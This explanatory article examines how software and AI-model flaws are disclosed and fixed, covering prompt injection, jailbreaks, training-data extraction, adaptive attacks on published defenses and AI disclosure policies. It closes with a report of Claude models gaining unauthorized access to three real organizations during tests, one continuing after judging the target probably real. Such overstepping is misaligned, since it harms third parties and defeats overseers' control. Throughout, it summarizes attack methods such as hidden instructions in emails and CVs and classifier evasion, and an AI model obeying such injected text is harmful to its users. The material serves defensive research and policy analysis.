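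Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws that had become public, and vendors usually publish a flaw when they have a fix, so his data leave out flaws still waiting for repair. This may explain why his results seem to contradict the long queues at open-source projects, where maintainers had fixed only a quarter of the checked reports from Anthropic. His estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. Anthropic had said in May that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk suggests that vendors may lack the capacity to fix those.

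Anthropic's later count is larger. CNA reported on 6 October that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500 by October. Anthropic had so far rated more than 33,000 as critical or high severity. It thinks the totals are too low and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

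These figures are self-reported, from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic sells the model that found the flaws. Still, the CVE list gained only 176,384 entries between January 2024 and October 2026. If a large fraction of the 129,000 are real, undiscovered flaws were far from running out when the search began. Not all of the 129,000 would get a CVE entry, since a company has no reason to publish a flaw in software that only it uses.

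### Attackers used about as many flaws as before

More disclosures give attackers more flaws they could exploit, which is the main harm from finding flaws in Rescorla's calculation. Mosk used data from CISA and the security company VulnCheck to check which published flaws attackers had exploited. The table shows how the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited changed relative to each comparison group, in percentage points. The share before the launch is in brackets.

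| Comparison group | Exploited within one month | Exploited within three months | Exploited before or on the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | −0.9 (1.4%) | −0.8 (1.7%), not significant | −0.8 (1.2%) |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | −0.6 (1.6%), not significant | −1.2 (1.9%) | −0.9 (1.4%) |

The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the decline is not significant against the other comparison group. Over three months, it is significant against that group but not against the Chinese firms. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", partly because the study has only thirteen treated firms.

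Even if the decline is real, attacks may not have fallen. Before the launch, the thirteen firms together published about 377 flaws a month, and attackers used about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms publish twice as many and attackers still use 6.5, the share falls to 0.9% but no one is safer. Mosk found roughly this. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms, nor did the number of zero-days.

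If partners were finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so it may be too early to tell. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect. Mosk's estimates can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

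The result still matters for Rescorla's argument because, if attackers did not use the additional flaws, disclosing them did little damage, at least in the first three months. When C_public is close to zero, even a small chance that attackers would have found a flaw justifies disclosing it. The new flaws were not obviously harmless, since a standard scoring system rated them as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones, and public exploit code grew about as fast as disclosures relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, the extra disclosures would become more dangerous once attackers can use AI to exploit more flaws at once.

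### Outside researchers moved elsewhere

The independent researchers who report flaws to large vendors had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms whom vendors or others had credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China, and they were just as likely to remain active.

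If this is right, some of the benefit spread to firms without the model. But the effect is small. Researchers who had mostly worked on the Glasswing firms' code each reported about one fewer flaw in it every two years. Their reports had also been drifting downward in 2025, so the launch may not explain all of the fall. Total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited reports in 2024.

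### Early access is not publication

Mosk's working paper covers only six months of data. Anthropic chose the participants, which are among the world's largest software producers, while the 27 named Chinese companies each published about five flaws a month. Chinese firms also work under different rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk found no sign that these rules changed around the launch, and he included entries from China's own database. But he can't rule out that Chinese firms found more flaws without publishing them, which would make the effect of Mythos Preview look larger than it was.

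He also had no data on whether users installed the fixes, and he counted the flaws that vendors disclosed, not those that remained. The Glasswing firms may have removed flaws faster than their programmers added new ones, but nobody has measured whether they did.

The program is also weak evidence for exposure hardening. Partners searched for flaws with a tool that outsiders lacked, and in most cases they could prepare a fix before anyone else knew of the flaw. Mosk measured the effect of this private early access. The announcement that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws was public, so Chinese firms could react to it too. Any hardening that the news alone caused in both groups would cancel out of his comparison. To measure that hardening, he would have needed firms that had not heard the news.

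In the earlier example with 100 flaws, early access raises only the defenders' chance of finding each one. If defenders go from 10% to 50% while attackers stay at 10%, attackers are left with 5 usable flaws instead of 9. If attackers then get an equally good tool and also reach 50%, they have 25. If defenders had used the head start to find 95% of the flaws, attackers would have 2 or 3.

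## What a patch can do for a flaw in an AI model

In the example with 100 flaws, attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have found and fixed it. AI products have many ordinary flaws that can be fixed this way. They also have flaws in the model itself, which developers can make harder to exploit but so far cannot remove.

### Bugs in the software around a model

A chatbot is a model inside ordinary software, such as the web page that displays its answers and the connections to a user's email and files. A programmer can find and correct the cause of a bug in that software. In 2023, for instance, ChatGPT's page would load images from any address on the internet, so an attacker who got the model to follow hidden instructions could send private data from a conversation to an outside server. The developer Simon Willison reported in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*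 that OpenAI had added a check on each image before the page loaded it. He found it odd that the company hadn't simply blocked outside images.

The check restricted one way data could leave. It did not change the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, because that tendency is not in the page's code.

### Flaws with no faulty line

Besides jailbreaks and prompt injection, researchers study two flaws in what models learn. An *adversarial example* is an input, often an image, altered so that a model misclassifies it. *Training data leakage* occurs when a model repeats text it memorized during training, which may include personal details.

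Programmers write the code that trains a model, but the model's behavior comes from the training itself, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well and then steers it toward helpful and harmless answers. No single number is a rule about which requests to refuse, so a developer cannot look up the rule and correct it. The developer can train the model further, which changes many numbers at once and may have side effects, or add safeguards around the model.

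In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained the difference for prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with a *parameterised query*, which keeps the user's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as an instruction.

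A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV, the model receives that sentence in the same form as the recruiter's request.

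SQL injection is a good example of how exposing a flaw can lead to better security. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, and the flaw is now rare in websites because developers adopted safer defaults after a decade of breaches. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, and he thinks it may never have a complete repair like the one for SQL injection.

### Patching an exploit without fixing the vulnerability

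In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped and produced other text, some of it from its training data. They confirmed this by collecting about nine terabytes of public web text and finding passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the output exactly. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later.

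According to SecurityWeek, the attack no longer worked by then. In a companion post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, the same researchers explained why they did not consider the problem fixed. The exploit was the request to repeat a word, which a company can stop with a filter or by training the model to refuse. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorized much of its training data and that an odd input could make it depart from its usual behavior. Other inputs might do the same. They compared the filter to a firewall that drops every web request containing a particular SQL command, which stops one attack but leaves the program as vulnerable as before. OpenAI's fix was not a patch in the software sense, because it did not remove the vulnerabilities.

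The case also shows that training a model out of a visible behavior can leave the cause in place and make the model look safer than it is. Under the usual tests, ChatGPT had seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. Under the new attack, it produced memorized text 150 times as often as under those tests, and three times as often as the base model, the version without chat training.

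Nasr and colleagues noticed the odd behavior on 11 July. In early August, before the team reported the flaw to OpenAI, several independent researchers also came across the behavior but did not realize that the output was training data.

### Blocking one input

A developer's quickest response to a reported attack is to block the input that caused it. This removes one exploit and may stop people who copy attacks from the internet, but it doesn't block reworded versions of the attack. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because attackers have "infinite ways" to rephrase an instruction.

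Developers can also filter inputs and outputs more broadly, or retrain the model to resist a whole class of attacks. They often report that such defenses stop nearly every attack, but they usually test them on a fixed set of old attacks. A real attacker can study the defense and change tactics.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

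| How the defense works | Defenses tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective wording to the model's instructions | 3 | 95% or more |
| Trains the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate detector to filter text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Relies on a check that the attacker does not know about | 2 | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knows the check; the other failed in every case |

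Against one of the retrained models, 2% of the attacks in a standard collection succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones. In a contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively beat every defense they faced, while the automated method succeeded in 69% of a comparable set of cases.

The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. A defense that fails this test may still stop an attacker with little time or money. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call useful but limited. They found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

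For a decade, researchers have published methods at leading conferences for defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, and others have regularly broken these defenses with variants of simple, known attacks. Generating new attacks continually during training has been more successful. It has given models real resistance, but only to the kinds of attack used in that training.

### Filters that improved

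Anthropic's filters are the best-documented case of a defense getting better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one model to check what users typed and another to check the answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, so it can update the filters for a new threat by changing the list and retraining them. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and blocked an additional 0.38% of harmless requests.

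In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, then looked for ways around the first version. They found that attackers could disguise a harmful exchange so that neither the question nor the answer looked harmful alone. Their new version checks the question and answer together. A first check, which uses little compute, reads the model's internal activity as it writes. It examines all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a second check that uses more compute.

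Paid testers tried to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
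| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap check first, stronger check second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, using the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version's rate is based on a single jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest version's rate, testers would expect to find about 3.7 in that many attempts, and they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together are better evidence of improvement, with 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest version's rate. Even this comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

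The new filters also add far less computation, about 1%. Anthropic says they refuse 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the original filters did. Much of that improvement came from better tuning of the old design, since the older version Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison already refused only 0.073%.

These defenses don't remove the flaw, as a software fix would. The filters cover only the subjects on their list, and the model still has the knowledge they are meant to withhold, because that part of it is working as designed. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program broke the version with two checks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

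The Institute's tests suggest that the effort attackers need is a better measure of progress than whether they succeed. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the Institute's testers found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. For requests about biological weapons, however, the expert time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an Institute researcher (Davies, 2025), gives the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one.

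This is a large improvement in a short time, but it is limited to the subjects where developers have invested the most. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content still took 10 minutes. He also found that general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. He concluded that safeguards improve when developers invest in them, and that more capable models are not automatically harder to break.

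### Retraining the model

Retraining changes how a model responds, whereas filters leave the model itself unchanged. OpenAI uses retraining to protect the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser it launched in October 2025. The agent can read a user's email and act on websites, so a message with hidden instructions can cause harm. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

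OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company found that attack. It trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarded it for success, and let it see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. When the attacking model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent to ignore it and uses the results to improve monitoring and other safeguards. This gives defenders a head start, much as Mythos Preview did for the Glasswing firms. But OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

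A model retrained on known attacks can still fail against new kinds. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a small study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated attack tools on the same model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed in 11.

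The larger collection also gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the models learned to resist those tricks and little else. The sample was small, with forty tasks, all chosen from those on which an unprotected model was known to fail. Still, the number of attacks found is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a developer has dealt with, just as the number of bug reports is a poor measure of how many bugs there are when many reports are duplicates.

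The researchers then built a tool that rewards variety in attacks, and they trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against these agents less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who revised their attempts around 250 times still broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. Defenses often reduce how many tasks an agent completes, but one retrained model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (65% against 62%), so it had not become safer by refusing to work. A detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one kind of attack, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its tasks because the detector threw away documents the agent needed.

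### Limiting what the system may do

David C thinks developers should assume that a model can be fooled and use safeguards in ordinary code to restrict the system's actions, whatever the model produces. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its authority. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If strangers can send email to an account, for example, the model that reads the email should not be able to move money.

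A rule that blocks an AI system from taking certain actions can be enforced exactly, because it is written in code and a bug in it can be traced to a faulty line. But it leaves the model as easy to fool as before, and it makes an agent less useful, since many people want an assistant that reads email and acts on it. It also does little about jailbreaks in which the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, because the system takes no action that a rule could block.

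The NCSC's David C writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and that developers should not use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI likewise calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering. But OpenAI hopes that continual retraining will make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive, and aims for users to trust an agent as they would a competent colleague. David C puts more weight on design, and the results with adaptive attackers support him. OpenAI also sells a product that depends on broad access, though it too advises users to let the agent work without being logged in where possible, and to check before it buys anything or sends a message.

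*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

### One flaw, several developers

Language models from different companies predict tokens from a single sequence and learn from overlapping collections of public text, and their developers use similar methods to teach them to refuse. A flaw that follows from any of these shared features is likely to appear in many models. According to Fortune (2025), Brave, a browser company that had reported a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser, warned that all AI browsers were open to attacks of this kind. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days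 in July, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

Like prompt injection, the 2001 flaws in SNMP software affected many vendors at once, but each vendor could correct its own copy of the faulty code. No AI developer has a correction for prompt injection to share, so each builds its own partial defenses.

The 2023 attack on ChatGPT shows that different companies' models can have the same vulnerability even if the same exploit doesn't work on all of them. Asking for endless repetition did not work on the other companies' production models that Nasr and colleagues tested, but every model they had ever studied memorized some of its training data. So someone who tests a reported attack on another company's model and sees it fail may conclude too quickly that the model is safe.

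A flaw shared by several companies' models complicates an embargo, because more companies have to know about it and more outsiders could find it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that affected several companies' products. Before publication, the researchers worked with the affected companies to put protections in place. They also sent advance copies of the paper to every company they thought might be affected, including those where they could not confirm that the attack worked. Another team independently found the same vulnerability at about the same time.

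Developers' defenses against the same attacks can differ enormously. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated toolkit against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for all the subjects tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

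These prices are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit with little effort, and FAR.AI says that experts could find many more jailbreaks in some models. The comparison between models matters more than the amounts, because FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack that other developers already defend against. The developers of the weaker models had therefore not adopted better defenses that already existed. An attacker can switch to another model when one refuses, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only from people who don't switch.

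### Updating a service and updating a download

Once a company that runs a model on its own servers has a better model or filter, it can switch every user to it within a day. OpenAI had already moved all Atlas users to the retrained agent when it announced the change. By contrast, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the PHP patch four weeks after its release. For hosted models, there is almost no patch gap, the delay in installing fixes that has undermined so many software patches.

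A flaw can persist after a patch if several services offer the same model. *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, an article in The Decoder, describes a test of the word-repetition attack on GPT-3.5 after OpenAI's fix in 2023. When the reporter used the model through Microsoft's cloud, it still stopped repeating the word and produced random text, although he could not confirm that the text was training data. When he used the same model through OpenAI's own service, it repeated the word without leaking anything.

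A hosted fix also reveals less than a software patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of PHP's code, but they can't inspect a model on a company's servers and have to work from its answers. Rescorla noted that his case against looking for flaws would change for a vendor that could repair flaws without revealing them, and hosted models come close to meeting that condition. But publishing the details of an attack remains risky even after every user has the update, because the vulnerability is usually still there and a description of one attack may suggest others. Nasr and colleagues accepted this risk when they published their 2025 attacks, arguing that developers would otherwise go on trusting defenses that only appeared to work.

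A patch for an open-weight model helps only if the person running the model installs it. A business that uses such a model to answer customers' email wants protection from prompt injection, so it has a reason to download an improved version, and the patch gap is much the same as for other software. In a jailbreak, however, the safeguard is supposed to stop the person running the model. Even after the developer releases a safer version, that person can keep the old one, switch off any filter that runs beside it, or retrain the model to stop refusing. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

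## Whether AI developers fix the flaws reported to them

FAR.AI found that some leading models were vulnerable to attacks that other developers already defend against, so the lack of a complete fix can't be the only reason flaws in models persist. A developer also has to hear about a flaw and have a reason to act. In software, vendors were about 2.5 times as likely to patch a flaw on any given day once it was public. Researchers can put the same pressure on an AI company only if the company accepts that what they found is a flaw and they can publish without fear of a lawsuit.

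### What AI companies accept as a flaw

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, from developers of large models to makers of coding assistants. The study found no public way to report a flaw at 96 companies (36%). Another 21 gave only a contact address, about 16% had a fuller policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a program that paid for valid reports.

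Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Of the other 216, 96 have no reporting channel and 120 have one but do not mention AI. Those 120 may still accept reports of AI flaws. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention them, but the company has patched one that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection. Only seven companies explicitly refused all reports about their AI. Companies that develop models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel.

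The table shows how often the policies that took a position on a type of flaw included it or ruled it out.

| Type of flaw | Included | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

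The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense if companies respond to the share of the harm they bear themselves, which Arora and colleagues called λ. A company loses directly if someone copies its model or if one customer can read another's data. A jailbreak may harm people who have never been its customers, so λ is much closer to zero.

The policies also cover few of the problems that become public. Piao and colleagues matched 47 of the companies to about 320 reported incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of those incidents, but only 5% of companies accept reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the gap because journalists notice a chatbot's false claims more easily than a flaw that an engineer fixes quietly.

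### OpenAI's and Google's reasons

OpenAI excluded model security issues from its paid program because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly." It said that solving them usually takes substantial research, and accepted reports about them through a separate, unpaid channel. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and preventing them completely may be infeasible. It also argued that the risk of abuse is often inherent in a product's features, and set up a separate program for reports of abuse.

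Reports can still help these companies, even though they are right that no patch removes the flaw. Anthropic expanded its own reward program to cover universal jailbreaks, and its filters have improved since the first version. Google's argument about the user's own session is reasonable when a person coaxes a chatbot into being rude, but it fails when the answer helps that person attack somebody else.

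Only two companies gave OpenAI's reason, that they could not patch the flaw. Eight said the reported problems had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results could not be reproduced reliably. Most companies that explained an exclusion were therefore disputing whether there was a flaw at all, much as software vendors once dismissed unpublished flaws as theoretical.

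Schneier's answer to those vendors was to publish a working attack. AI researchers may find this harder. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the necessary testing, and that developers have told some researchers to redact their findings. A safe-harbor clause promises researchers who follow the rules some protection from legal action. Such clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. On those figures, only about a fifth of the 264 companies offer one.

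### How a report would reach a developer

Two proposals would create a more standard process for handling reports of AI flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw relative to the *model card*, a document in which the developer states what the model is for and what its known limits are. The paper takes this approach because people expect a model to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one email has no flaw worth reporting, and even thousands of misses may be within its normal error rate, but a repeatable way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting.

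Suppose the developer of an image generator states in the card that the pictures are free of demographic bias, and a user finds that requests for a doctor nearly always produce men. The report would move through these steps:

1. The user sends the developer the requests, the resulting pictures and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that the pictures support the claim, then decides whether the problem falls within the card's terms. It can reject the report if the sample is biased, for instance because the user picked out the worst pictures.
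3. If the developer rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine data that the developer does not want to show the user.
4. If the developer or the panel accepts the report, the system keeps the examples and runs them again on later versions of the model, in case the problem returns.

With the panel, the developer would no longer be the only judge of its own product. But the developer would still write the card, and Cattell and colleagues would let it exclude known problems that it has no intention or ability to resolve within a year. One of their sample exclusions covers prompt injection in a language model released without protections. The flaws that are hardest to fix could therefore be excluded before anyone reported them. This risk is limited because uses of a model that become common would be added to the card even if the developer had not planned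 for them, and because the panel could recommend publishing a serious problem that the card does not cover.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that addresses the earlier problem of whom to tell about a flaw. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accept anonymous reports and eight coordinate with other organizations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 questions. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models asked where to report it, and often had to fill in a different form for each company.

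The reporting tool FLARE-AI accepts every kind of AI flaw, following earlier work that Longpre and others published in 2025. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. The tool directs people with such material to the proper authorities. Everyone else fills in at least six fields, downloads the finished report and can send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once.

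| System | Who receives the report | If the developer rejects it | When something must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC, which contacts the vendor | CERT/CC can publish anyway | Publication, typically after 45 days |
| CVE | An organization authorized to number flaws, which may be the vendor | Appeal to MITRE, which manages the list | No date for a fix |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | The developer | Appeal to the independent panel | No date for a fix |
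| FLARE-AI | Whomever the reporter selects | Each recipient follows its own rules | No date for a fix |

None of these systems can force a company to fix a flaw. CERT/CC can set a date for publication, but neither of the AI proposals has an equivalent. Researchers can set their own deadline, as Nasr and colleagues did when they gave OpenAI 90 days, or use FLARE-AI to send the report to CERT/CC as well. CERT/CC has handled such a case before, in 2019, when it published a note on a way to bypass Cylance's antivirus software, which used a machine learning model to recognize malicious programs. The flaw never received a CVE entry, which shows that such problems don't fit easily into the existing list.

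People disagree about whether AI needs its own disclosure system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop whose participants thought the existing processes were probably broad enough for many AI flaws and saw no need for separate ones. Cattell and colleagues think those processes cannot handle disputes over bias, where the evidence is statistical and both sides may have an agenda. Both views can be right, since the workshop was mainly about attacks. CERT/CC's process seems adequate for prompt injection that exposes a customer's files, and the panel would matter most for complaints that don't involve a break-in.

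Sending one report to many companies is also risky. People who had been told early caused the PHP embargo to fail, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that gathering reports of unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but each recipient still has a copy. It can also be unclear who should be told. Hall and colleagues ask whether a researcher who finds a model repeating private text from its training data should notify the developer, the owner of the data or the people described in it. The interests of these three parties may conflict.

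### What a fix rate would have to count

Project Zero counts how often software vendors meet its deadline, but the studies of AI reporting include no comparable count for AI developers. Piao and colleagues counted policies rather than repairs. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 65% gave a timetable for responding to reports, but a company can respond on time without fixing the flaw. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect of their tool on reporting and coordination to future research.

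Developers' responses have varied. Cursor patched its flaw, which let attackers run code. Nicholas Boucher and others told several companies that hidden characters in a text could disrupt their commercial language models, but Piao and colleagues note that Boucher's group received little response and that most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. These two cases fit a pattern in which companies fix flaws that resemble ordinary software bugs and put off others, but they are too few to establish it.

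Calculating how often developers fix reported flaws requires the reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish them or share them with competitors. It also requires knowing which version of the model each report concerned. Companies change hosted models without telling users, so outsiders often cannot reproduce a problem later or tell when it went away.

The largest difficulty is deciding what counts as fixed. The automatic retests that Cattell and colleagues propose would show whether the reported examples still worked, which is more than outsiders know now. But a retrained model can pass these retests and still fail against attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues found. A useful test would also have to try new variations of the reported attacks and record how much effort it took to find one that worked.

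### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix

Participants in the 2022 workshop disagreed about whether to publish a flaw that has no patch. One argued that secrecy becomes more valuable in that case, because publication makes an attack more likely and users have no patch to install. Another argued that if no patch is coming, users gain nothing from an embargo and should hear of the flaw quickly so that they can protect themselves in other ways. Musser and colleagues report that participants reached no consensus on whether to change the usual embargo, though many opposed publishing every vulnerability.

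Hall and colleagues favor openness, and their history of anonymized data comes close to a separate argument about unfixable flaws. Companies and governments used to remove names from sensitive records and publish them, believing that nobody could tell whose records they were. Around 2000, researchers began to identify people in this data, including in medical records and Netflix viewing histories.

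Critics had warned that people could be identified from anonymized data, but organizations took the risk seriously only after researchers demonstrated attacks. Nobody found a way to make anonymization perfect, but researchers developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for measuring and limiting how much published statistics reveal about any one person. Organizations also now seem less willing to publish data that would do damage if someone identified the people in it. These changes did not help people whose records were already public, because nobody could take the records back.

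Exposure helped in this case because the organizations holding the data could stop publishing it. Prompt injection is similar because a business that learns its email assistant is vulnerable can stop it from making payments. Keeping the flaw secret from that business leaves it at risk for no good reason. Jailbreaks are different because the user is the attacker. The possible victims of a weapon cannot protect themselves by reading how someone got a model to describe it, and the developer is the one who needs the details.

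This strengthens the case for secrecy about jailbreaks, but only about the method. A researcher can report that a model's safeguards failed after ten minutes of expert work without publishing the attack. Customers and governments can then put pressure on the developer, while other attackers learn little more than that an attack is possible. Culp wanted something similar for software in 2001, except that he expected a patch to come first. Withholding the attack does not help researchers who want to check the claim or test their own defenses, and a developer can more easily dismiss an attack that outsiders have not seen. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, mainly because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix.

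### Anthropic's review after the Hugging Face break-in

The workshop participants also worried that AI flaws attract so much attention that companies would rather not look for them. In July 2026, one company's disclosure led another to look. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that someone had broken into its systems, but did not name the intruder. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had broken in during a security test.

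Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. It said it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026). According to Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July after it noticed suspicious records, found all three incidents the next day, notified the affected organizations on 27 July, and made the incidents public on 30 July.

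The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies' systems during testing* that Anthropic did not discover the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Anthropic itself credited additional monitoring of its tests. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic added the monitoring because of what had happened at OpenAI. That is likely, since Anthropic had found nothing in three months and then found all three incidents within three days of OpenAI's announcement.

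This is good evidence that disclosure can make another company look for the same problem, but weaker evidence that the problem then gets fixed. Within a week of the discovery, Anthropic promised to monitor test records more closely, improve its tools for investigating them, and check the systems of outside testing partners more rigorously. It also urged other AI laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

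The promises also mainly covered the part of the problem that resembles ordinary software. Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the tests, had misunderstood whether the test machines could reach the internet, and engineers can correct that mistake. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the model's values, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation. But in the most serious case, the model continued after concluding that its target was probably real, in some runs reasoning that the target must still be part of the exercise. Cutting off internet access prevents the damage but doesn't change how the model reasons.

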